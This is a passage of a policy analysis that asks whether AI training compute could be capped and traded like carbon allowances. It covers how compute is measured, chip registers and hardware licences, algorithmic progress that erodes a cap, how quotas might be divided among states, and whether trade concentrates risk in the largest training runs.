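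No government has since adopted a tradable compute quota. European law uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but only to identify models whose developers must meet extra duties, such as evaluating them for risks. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all G20 members endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026. These call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, whereas a tradable quota would need someone to issue allowances and inspect data centres. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, also agreed in 2026 to found the organization, which China had proposed.

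## Can training compute be counted as reliably as carbon dioxide?

Training compute can probably be counted as reliably as carbon dioxide in large data centres whose owners cooperate. Inspectors would have more trouble with chips elsewhere, and governments would first have to agree which calculations count as training. Even if the count were perfect, developers would still find ways to get more capability out of the same compute every year, a problem that carbon markets barely have.

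### Two calculations

No government measures the carbon dioxide that leaves every chimney and exhaust pipe. Statisticians work out how much fuel the country burned from records of production, trade and tax, then multiply by the fuel's carbon content. Burning a tonne of coal that is 70 per cent carbon produces

$$0.70 \times \frac{44}{12} \approx 2.6 \text{ tonnes}$$

of carbon dioxide, because 12 tonnes of carbon combine with oxygen to make 44 tonnes of the gas. It hardly matters who burns the coal or why. In countries with good energy statistics, the estimate is usually within about 5 per cent of the truth. Poor statistics cause larger errors. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17 per cent for some years.

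The equivalent sum for a training run is

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}.$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, on 10,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and utilisation is 40 per cent:

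$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

An inspector can easily count chips and days, but utilisation is harder to check. The total would be $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ at 50 per cent. The inspector can compare the result with a rule-of-thumb estimate based on the model's size. A model with 170 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens also needs about $10^{25}$ FLOP, so a developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify two sets of records consistently.

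European developers already make such estimates. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on how to make them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the same two methods, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's design. Developers must keep records of their method and notify regulators within two weeks of reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

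PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimates have to be accurate to within 30 per cent. That is accurate enough to decide which models need closer attention, but loose for a market. If developers' reported use added up to a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, but each had used 30 per cent more than it reported, the true total would be $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A trading scheme would need readings from the chips.

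### Tracking the chips

Compute has some practical advantages over carbon. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A government can also withhold chips from a buyer more easily than it can withhold an algorithm. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. According to *The Closing Window*, new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Even so, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

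A register of chips would resemble fuel statistics, but it would give only an upper limit on the compute used for training. A power station burns a tonne of coal once, and the carbon dioxide follows from the chemistry. A chip lasts for years, and its owner can use it to train models, run them for customers or leave it idle. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP a year, so the owners of a million registered H100s could train with at most about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP a year at that utilisation.

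Usage records could fill that gap. Cloud companies already log how long each customer uses their chips for billing, and Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies and developers to report training compute. Developers that own their chips have no billing records, so inspectors would have to rely on internal logs. They could compare these logs with electricity use, since 10,000 busy H100s draw more than 10 megawatts once servers and cooling are included. But power readings alone don't reliably show whether the chips were training a model or running one.

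### An allowance that switches on the chip

Some researchers would build the limit into the hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that any cluster capable of $10^{18}$ operations a second, roughly a thousand H100s, should need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would receive data on the cluster's activity with each request for more computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes tamper-proof limits on FLOP and "offline licensing", which would let a chip check its licence without a constant connection to the regulator.

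These proposals aim to limit training and do not involve trade, but the licence could itself be the allowance:

1. A regulator issues a digital licence for $10^{24}$ FLOP to a particular cluster and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chips check the signature and count their operations.
3. When they reach the limit, they stop until the owner loads another licence.
4. An owner that wants to sell returns its unused licence, and the regulator issues one for the same amount to the buyer's chips.

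Under Kyoto, states had to match their emissions with allowances only years after emitting, which gave Canada time to withdraw first. With licensed chips, a developer would need the allowance before it could train. A state could not sell its allowances and still use the compute unless it tampered with the chips. Tampering is a serious risk because the chips would be in the state's own territory.

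Little of this exists yet:

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Operators' usage logs and bills | In use, but private |
| Reports of training compute to a regulator | Required in the European Union |
| International register of AI chips | Proposed |
| Monitoring that separates training from running models without exposing trade secrets | Under research |
| Chips that count operations and stop without a licence | Proposed, and not ready to deploy |

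The United States also introduced a reporting rule in 2023, but President Trump revoked it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Aguirre expects that software updates could add many of the necessary functions to existing chips, but that a robust system would need new generations of hardware. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to cover millions of chips designed without a secure meter.

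If states did not trust the meters, they could give one another full access to records of what their chips were doing. *The Closing Window* describes a last resort in which states switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but the owners lose all the income from running existing models.

### What a register would miss

Developers can divide a training run among several sites. This would undermine a quota less than it would undermine a limit on the size of each run, because the compute used at all the sites still counts toward the quota if each site has a meter. Compute at sites too small to register could be missed. Governments could lower the registration threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more owners.

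Smugglers can also move chips without leaving records, and some states may refuse to join. Others might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, much as refrigerant factories had a reason to raise their output before the CDM fixed their limits. A government with no secret training project may be unable to prove this to its rivals without opening its military data centres to them. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblower reports. These methods might find most large facilities, but nobody has tested them together on AI chips.

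A small gap in the count also matters more for compute than for carbon. A country that overlooks 1.5 per cent of its emissions causes about 1.5 per cent more warming than its accounts imply. Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5 per cent of existing AI chips, which would be 150,000 if the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s. *The Closing Window* says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A nearly complete count could therefore still miss enough chips for the kind of training run that the treaty was meant to prevent, if one group controlled them.

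### Which calculations count as training?

Governments have not agreed on a definition of training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. They leave out earlier test runs and fine-tuning, which adapts the model afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Aguirre would also include the compute used to train that other model.

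Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the final pre-training run, $2 \times 10^{25}$ for discarded trial runs, and $10^{25}$ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. It uses another $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ to generate synthetic data with an older model, which took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train.

| What counts | Total in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP |
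|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 5 |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 6.5 |
| The same, plus discarded trials | 8.5 |
| Aguirre's rule, with the older model's training but not the discarded trials | 16.5 |

The highest total is more than three times the lowest, although the chips did the same work in every case. Aguirre's rule makes sense for judging how capable a single model might be, since the new model benefits from the older one's training. It would not suit a quota, because if ten new models learned from the same older model, the developer would need allowances for the older model's training ten more times. A quota should count each operation once, when the chip performs it, and include discarded trials because they use compute too.

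That rule would settle several disputes but not the one over inference. Running a popular model can eventually take far more compute than training it did. If a quota covered both, it would limit the use of existing models as well as the development of new ones. If it exempted inference, inspectors would have to distinguish it from training, which is becoming harder. Generating synthetic data is inference, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of it because the model has to attempt each task before it can learn from the result. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem.

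The unit also needs a definition. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit numbers. A treaty would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation uses as much of an allowance as a 16-bit operation or half as much.

The Kyoto Protocol also had boundary problems. For example, fuel for international flights and shipping did not count towards any state's target. But developers can move work between training and inference more easily than companies could shift fuel use from one category to another.

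### A unit that buys more each year

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2012 warmed the atmosphere about as much as a tonne emitted in 2008. Scientists sometimes revise the conversion rates for other gases, but the changes are modest. A tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period and 25 in its second.

The value of a FLOP changes much faster because of algorithmic progress: better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a fixed cap of $K$ FLOP allows as much after $t$ years as

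$$K g^t$$

Effective compute is the number of FLOP that would have been needed at the start to achieve the same result. If the effective compute from each FLOP triples every year, a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP permits the equivalent of $3 \times 10^{27}$ after one year and $9 \times 10^{27}$ after two. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator has to cut the cap by two thirds every year, to $3.3 \times 10^{26}$ and then $1.1 \times 10^{26}$.

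The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and compared models' scores with their training compute. Its central estimate is 6 times a year, but this depends heavily on how much a model improves with extra compute. Only three families of models had suitable data, and the estimate is 4 or 5 times a year using two of them and 20 using the third.

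MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for each level. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement is 60-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Reported range | Effective compute after two years | Yearly cut needed to stand still |
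|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 9 times | 67% |
| Ho and Denain | 6 | 1 to 50 | 36 times | 83% |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 to 200 | 256 times | 94% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2 to 200 | 3,600 times | 98% |

The range for MIRI applies to its forecast of about 20 times for the following year. The range for Ho and Besiroglu is a recalculation with newer data, reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That article's own guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

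Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Developers can catch up with little compute by training a small model on a larger one's output, because the usual count excludes the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. This method does not by itself produce a model better than any before it. A regulator who wants to keep an existing dangerous capability out of more hands should therefore track the catch-up rate, while one who wants to slow the most advanced models needs the rate at the frontier, which may be lower. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate both rates.

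### Would progress continue under a cap?

The estimates all come from years in which developers were rapidly increasing their compute. Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured progress may result from that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training older and newer kinds of model at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

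Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates from these experiments that efficiency gains independent of scale were only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 9 per cent a year. If a cap stopped runs from growing and only that kind of progress continued, the regulator would have to lower the cap by just 8 per cent a year to offset it. But the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. They also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress.

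Developers would also change their research under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, capabilities might stagnate, or researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past data cannot show which effect would be larger, because no government has capped leading developers' compute.

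An error in either direction would have serious consequences. Suppose the regulator cuts the cap by two thirds a year. If the true rate of progress is a factor of 6 a year, effective compute still doubles each year. If it is a factor of 1.09, effective compute falls by 87 per cent in two years, and the treaty blocks far more training than its members intended.

A shrinking cap would also give developers a growing incentive to cheat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A developer following that trend would want five times as much compute after one year, while a cap that fell by two thirds would allow it a third as much, a fifteenfold gap. Cheating would also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines a threefold yearly gain from algorithmic progress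 with a 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar. At those rates, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 26 million next year and 7 million the year after, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

The drift also complicates multi-year compliance periods and banking, which carbon markets could copy from one another with little change. If a compute quota covered five years, as Kyoto's targets did, and the value of a FLOP tripled each year, a FLOP used in the fifth year would be worth 81 used in the first. Developers would then have a reason to save their quota and train at the end. Banking unused allowances creates the same problem between periods. The regulator could reduce the value of each saved allowance by two thirds every year, or make allowances expire quickly.

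All these adjustments require an up-to-date estimate of progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of tests and lowering the cap when one matches the previous best performance with less compute. That relies on developers to reveal how efficient their methods are, but a large improvement could lead to a lower cap. They would therefore have a reason to keep their best methods secret or hold back during the tests, much as CDM developers had a reason to understate the profits of a wind farm.

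## Who would pay and who would gain if compute quotas were traded?

The United States would bear most of the cost of a limit on training compute, because most of the world's AI chips are there. If states could trade, American buyers would also pay other states for allowances, and the amount would depend on how negotiators divided the quotas.

### Who has the compute now

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself. These estimates come largely from customs records. Epoch AI earlier estimated China's share at 15 per cent, based on large clusters in May 2025, so the Chinese figure depends a good deal on the method.

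The American share is rising. The United States accounted for 78 per cent of the compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the newer estimates. The same report puts China's share of all AI chips at about 18 per cent by number, but many of these are weaker models, so a quota based on past chip numbers would give China nearly twice as much as one based on past computing power.

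Most other countries have very little AI compute. The European Union hosted less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's *The Compute Coalition* (2026). They found no large AI cluster publicly known to be running in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6 per cent.

American developers would have to give up the most training under a cap, but countries that expect to expand their compute would lose too. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A cap based on past use would block much of that growth while letting the United States keep most of its existing compute.

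States that rent out data centres would lose business. In November 2026 the United States began to restrict how much computing power data centres abroad may supply to Chinese companies. Most analysts expected Malaysia to lose more than its neighbours, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. A cap on training would similarly reduce demand for such data centres.

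### An invented example with three states

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three states use compute for training. F hosts the leading developers, G has a smaller industry and H has very little. If a state already uses $x$ units of compute, one more unit is worth $100-x$ to F, $60-x$ to G and $20-x$ to H. Without a limit, each state adds compute until another unit is worth nothing, so F uses 100 units, G uses 60 and H uses 20, or 180 in total.

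A treaty then caps the total at 90. A state that gives up $c$ units loses $c^2/2$ in value, because the first unit it gives up is worth almost nothing and the last is worth $c$. If each state gets a quota of half its past use, F gives up 50 units and loses 1,250. G loses 450 and H loses 50, for a total of 1,750.

Trade helps here as it did for states A and B, because F's next unit is worth 50 and H's is worth 10. The price settles at 35. At that price, F wants 65 units, G wants 25, and H wants none because even its most valuable unit is worth only 20.

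| | F | G | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Cost without trade | 1,250 | 450 | 50 | 1,750 |
| Use after trade | 65 | 25 | 0 | 90 |
| Value forgone after trade | 612.5 | 612.5 | 200 | 1,425 |
| Payment for allowances | 525 | −175 | −350 | 0 |
| Net cost | 1,137.5 | 437.5 | −150 | 1,425 |

All three states do better with trade than without it, and H ends up 150 better off than it would be with no cap.

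Now suppose the treaty gives each state an equal quota of 30. The price is still 35, and the states still use 65, 25 and 0 units, so the total cost is again 1,425. But F has to buy 35 units instead of 15:

| | F | G | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Cost without trade | 2,450 | 450 | 0 | 2,900 |
| Payment for allowances | 1,225 | −175 | −1,050 | 0 |
| Net cost after trade | 1,837.5 | 437.5 | −850 | 1,425 |

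F's net cost of 1,837.5 is higher than the 1,250 it would pay under past-use quotas without trade. H gains 850, partly by selling 10 units it would never have used, which are much like Russia's surplus allowances under Kyoto.

As with emissions, the allocation changes only who bears the cost:

$$\text{net cost} = \text{value forgone} + 35 \times (\text{use} - \text{quota})$$

Moving one unit of quota from F to H costs F 35, gives H 35 and changes nothing else. F would prefer trading to untraded quotas based on past use only if it received at least about 47 units, a little over half the total. A frontier state might therefore reject trading if it came with a much smaller quota.

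### Four ways to divide a quota

Negotiators could base quotas on past use, population or income, or they could auction the allowances. The table compares rough shares of AI compute with shares of world population and of world income at market exchange rates. The last two columns show what each place would pay or receive for every $100 of allowances worldwide, if each still had its current share of compute after trading.

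| | AI compute | Population | Income | Result of population quotas | Result of income quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 26% | Pays $68 | Pays $46 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 17% | Receives $7 | Receives $7 |
| European Union | under 5% | 5% | 18% | About even | Receives at least $13 |
| India | 1.6% | 18% | 4% | Receives $16 | Receives $2 |

Basing quotas on past use would suit the United States, which would owe almost nothing. China would object that American export controls have held down its use since 2022 and that this rule would make their effect permanent. China would also have to choose between revealing its smuggled chips and giving up any quota for them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

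The choice of base year would matter more than it did for carbon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the compute OpenAI uses grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A late base year would favour the developers that had grown fastest. If governments announced it in advance, developers could inflate their use, as some refrigerant factories probably did.

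Negotiators would also have to decide which country the compute counts towards when a developer rents chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute this way. Another ChinaTalk article, *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, puts the share at two-fifths. Malaysia and its neighbours would receive the allowances for this compute if quotas were based on where the chips are, whereas China would receive them if quotas were based on who uses the chips.

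Quotas based on population would appeal to India and most poorer countries. The moral argument for them is that everyone has an equal claim to a technology that will affect them. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) describes an essay by Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University, who argues that the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for and how governments regulate it. He was not writing about quotas, but his argument could also support equal shares per person.

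Income quotas would suit the European Union and other rich places with few AI chips. They would cost the United States less than population quotas would, but poor countries would see little reason to support a rule that gives rich countries more allowances per person.

The effect of an auction depends on who keeps the money. In the invented example, selling 90 units at 35 raises 3,150. If the treaty returned a third of this to each state, the net costs would be the same as with equal quotas. If an international body kept it all, even H would lose 200, and F would lose 2,887.5. Each government could instead auction its own quota at home. That would not change what states owed one another, but developers would pay their government for allowances they might otherwise get free. Finance ministries would probably like this version, and developers would oppose it.

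A compromise would base quotas on past use at first, then move gradually towards equal shares per person. The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed this for carbon and called it "contraction and convergence". In the example, F's net cost would rise from 1,137.5 to 1,837.5 as its quota fell from 50 to 30, giving F more and more reason to leave. The carbon version would also have taken decades, and nobody can predict what a FLOP will be worth that far ahead.

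The United States is the only government to have drawn up national limits on compute, and it used none of these rules. Its AI diffusion rule of 2025 sorted countries mainly by their relations with Washington. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026 and said that nobody had ever enforced it.

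### What states without frontier developers could sell

If quotas were based on past training compute, most states would have almost nothing to sell. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

If quotas were allocated in proportion to all AI compute, including chips that only run models, the other countries would share about 18 per cent. H gains from trade in the example partly because it starts with 11 per cent of all compute, far more than India has. With 1.6 per cent of the 90 units, India could sell at most 1.4 units, for about 50, which is less than a twentieth of F's net cost.

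States without chips would also struggle to bargain for more. A developing country in climate talks could plausibly threaten to build coal-fired power stations. A country without AI chips cannot make a similar threat on its own, because it would need to import the chips, and the United States controls exports of most of the best ones.

States with cheap finance, available electricity and fast construction have more leverage, because training could move there if they stayed outside the treaty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled what a 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in ten countries. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. They acknowledge that the model makes many contestable assumptions, but it suggests that companies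 held back in the United States would have reasonable alternatives. Negotiators would therefore have more reason to offer generous quotas to states like the United Arab Emirates than to the poorest countries.

### Would Congress accept the payments?

Suppose all the world's allowances are worth 100 billion dollars a year. This figure is invented but plausible, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about 50 billion on compute in 2026. Under the assumptions in the last table, American buyers would pay 68 billion dollars a year with population quotas and 46 billion with income quotas. By comparison, Canada's government left Kyoto rather than pay a bill it estimated at 14 billion dollars for the whole five years.

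Some of the money would go to China. American officials describe AI as a contest with China, and IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the American share to keep growing. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and it is hard to imagine so many senators voting to send tens of billions of dollars a year to other countries, including a rival, for permission to use American chips. This is a political judgement, since no legislature has voted on anything similar.

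The treaty could let developers buy allowances directly, as European companies bought CERs, so Congress would not necessarily have to spend public money. Developers would then bear the cost and could pass some of it on to customers at home and abroad. But developers would lobby against the treaty, and opponents could still add up the payments and publish the total.

The United States can also restrict other countries' compute without paying them. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the November 2026 rule, a company needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. A senator could reasonably ask why the country should buy allowances from China when it can withhold chips instead.

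Supporters of a treaty would have to reply that export controls don't limit American training, can't stop all smuggling and don't let inspectors into Chinese data centres. Payments might be worthwhile if they got China to accept limits and inspections that export controls could never achieve. Even so, the United States would probably insist on quotas close to past use, which would leave the rest of the world with little to gain from trade.

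### A market with few buyers

The example assumes that no state can influence the price. But if F is the only large buyer, it can push the price down by buying less. With past-use quotas, F does best by buying 10 units instead of 15, and the price falls from 35 to 30. With equal quotas, F needs many more allowances and gains much more from holding back:

| | Past use, competitive | Past use, F holds back | Equal, competitive | Equal, F holds back |
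|---|---|---|---|---|
| F buys | 15 | 10 | 35 | 23.3 |
| Price | 35 | 30 | 35 | 23.3 |
| F's net cost | 1,137.5 | 1,100 | 1,837.5 | 1,633 |
| H's gain | 150 | 100 | 850 | 500 |
| Total cost | 1,425 | 1,450 | 1,425 | 1,561 |

With equal quotas, H loses 350 of the 850 it could have expected from the allocation. A generous quota is therefore worth less when the state that most needs to buy it can dictate the price. A minimum price could prevent this. At a floor of 35, F gains nothing by buying less, so it buys the competitive amount. But the regulator would have to know the competitive price, and a floor set too high would block useful trades.

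If governments did the trading, the United States would be in roughly F's position. If developers traded, there would be more buyers, though not many. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading American-owned developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100s:

| Developer | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
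| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for more than half of the five developers' total compute. The figures include compute for running models, so they are only a rough guide to who would buy training allowances. Competition among the five would normally push the price up, unless they colluded or the American government bought on behalf of all of them. Smaller developers might also take part, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not go to the leading developers.

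Companies that own the chips could have another kind of market power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A cloud company that competes with its customers could buy up allowances and offer them only on bad terms, or only to developers that also rented its chips.

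### Losses that reach users abroad

The example counts only what each state gains from its own training, but people all over the world use models from a few countries. OpenAI has around a billion users, about three times the population of the United States, so most must live elsewhere. If a cap delays better models, users abroad lose something too, and quotas based on past compute use would give their governments little to sell to make up for it.

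Suppose people in H gain 3 from using F's models for every 10 that F's developers gain from training. With past-use quotas and trade, F gives up 612.5, so users in H lose about 184, which turns H's gain of 150 into a loss of 34. Without trade, F would give up 1,250, users in H would lose 375, and H's total loss would be 425. H therefore has more reason to sell to F than the price alone provides.

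The example also leaves out the reason for having a cap. If less training makes a disaster less likely, every state benefits, including those that pay nothing. F might accept a net cost of 1,837.5 if it valued the extra safety at more than that, though it would still prefer a larger quota. The calculation also treats F's extra compute as harmless to G and H, which is doubtful if the states are military rivals.

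### Early prices for compute

Negotiators would want to estimate what allowances were worth before dividing them, and chip rental prices offer a starting point. CME Group (2026), which runs American futures exchanges, announced plans to launch two compute futures on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. A future is a contract that fixes a price now for a later date. These two track the hourly cost of renting two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*, reports that the trader Don Wilson expects such contracts to lower the cost of capital for AI companies.

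The rental price of chips helps to estimate the price of an allowance, which a developer would pay on top of rent. Suppose an H100 rents for 2 dollars an hour and sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP then takes about 694,000 chip-hours and costs 1.4 million dollars in rent. A developer that valued the run at 5 million dollars would pay up to 3.6 million for the allowance.

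Chip rents and allowance prices could move in opposite directions once a cap took effect. If the cap left many chips idle and the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same developer would pay up to $4.3 million for the allowance. Negotiators who relied on futures prices from an uncapped market would then underestimate a quota's value.

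## Does it matter who ends up with the compute?

Who ends up with the compute matters a great deal if the danger comes from the largest single training run. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever a factory emits it, so governments can let carbon allowances go to the highest bidder without making the climate worse. A market in compute allowances would also move training to the highest bidders, but those bidders might be the developers whose models people have most reason to fear.

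### What makes training dangerous?

In the three-state example, a treaty caps total training at 90 units. With trade, F, the state with the leading developers, uses 65 units instead of 50, while G uses 25 instead of 30 and H uses none instead of 10. Suppose each state has one developer, which uses all of the state's units on a single training run.

| If danger depends on | Before trade | After trade | Effect of trade |
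|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 90 | 90 | None |
| The largest run | 50 | 65 | 30% higher |
| The number of developers | 3 | 2 | A third lower |

If every run added equally to methods and knowledge that soon spread to everyone, only total compute would matter, as with carbon emissions, and trading quotas would be harmless.

The largest run matters most if new dangers appear when a model becomes more capable than any before it. Scher and colleagues seem to take this view, since their draft treaty limits the size of each run but not the total. Christoph sees it as an advantage that trading moves scarce compute to "the highest-value uses", but for a leading developer that use is probably a model bigger than its rivals'. Negotiators could not prevent this by giving F a smaller quota. With equal quotas of 30, F would still buy enough to reach 65, which would more than double its largest run.

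The number of developers matters if each one adds to the chance of a serious mistake. The AI Futures Project gives an example of three leading companies and a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If each company runs that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 30 per cent. With two companies it is 21 per cent. Trade that pushed out the third company would therefore reduce the risk, as long as the other two did not become riskier as they grew. It would also concentrate power over AI in fewer companies. In reply to a critic of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers named the spread of frontier AI across more companies and countries as an advantage of Plan A.

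One formula covers most of the ground between these views. Let $x_i$ be the compute that developer $i$ uses, and suppose that total danger is

$$\sum_i x_i^k.$$

If $k = 1$, only the total amount of compute matters. If doubling a run more than doubles its danger, $k$ is above 1 and trade increases the danger. In the example, trade raises danger by 39 per cent at $k = 2$ and lowers it by 17 per cent at $k = 0.5$. Nobody has measured $k$, and the true relationship between a run's size and its danger may not be smooth. If a run becomes dangerous only above 60 units, trade makes the first dangerous run possible, but if the threshold is 28 units, trade cuts the number of developers who can cross it from two to one.

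### Pollutants that do more harm in some places

Economists have studied a similar problem with smoke and acid rain, which harm the people downwind. Montgomery's solution was a separate set of licences for each place the pollution reaches. If each tonne from a power station adds three units of pollution to the air of one town and one unit to another, the owner needs three licences per tonne for the first town and one for the second. Trading then meets the air standard in every town at the lowest cost, but a factory that affects twenty towns has to trade in twenty markets. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg, 1983) proposed a simpler system with one kind of permit that allows a trade only if it does not break the air standard anywhere.

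Another approach is to make a ton count for more where it does more harm. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated the damage from one more ton of pollution at each of about 10,000 American sources. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, a ton of sulphur dioxide from Hudson County, just upwind of New York City, did as much harm as 50 tons from rural Klamath County, Oregon. Under the ton-for-ton rules of the time, a plant in Hudson County could buy one allowance from Klamath County and emit one more ton, which left total emissions unchanged but increased the damage. With a trading ratio of 50 to 1, the plant would need 50 Klamath allowances for that ton. Muller and Mendelsohn calculated that such ratios would save $310 million to $940 million a year in the sulphur dioxide market for power stations.

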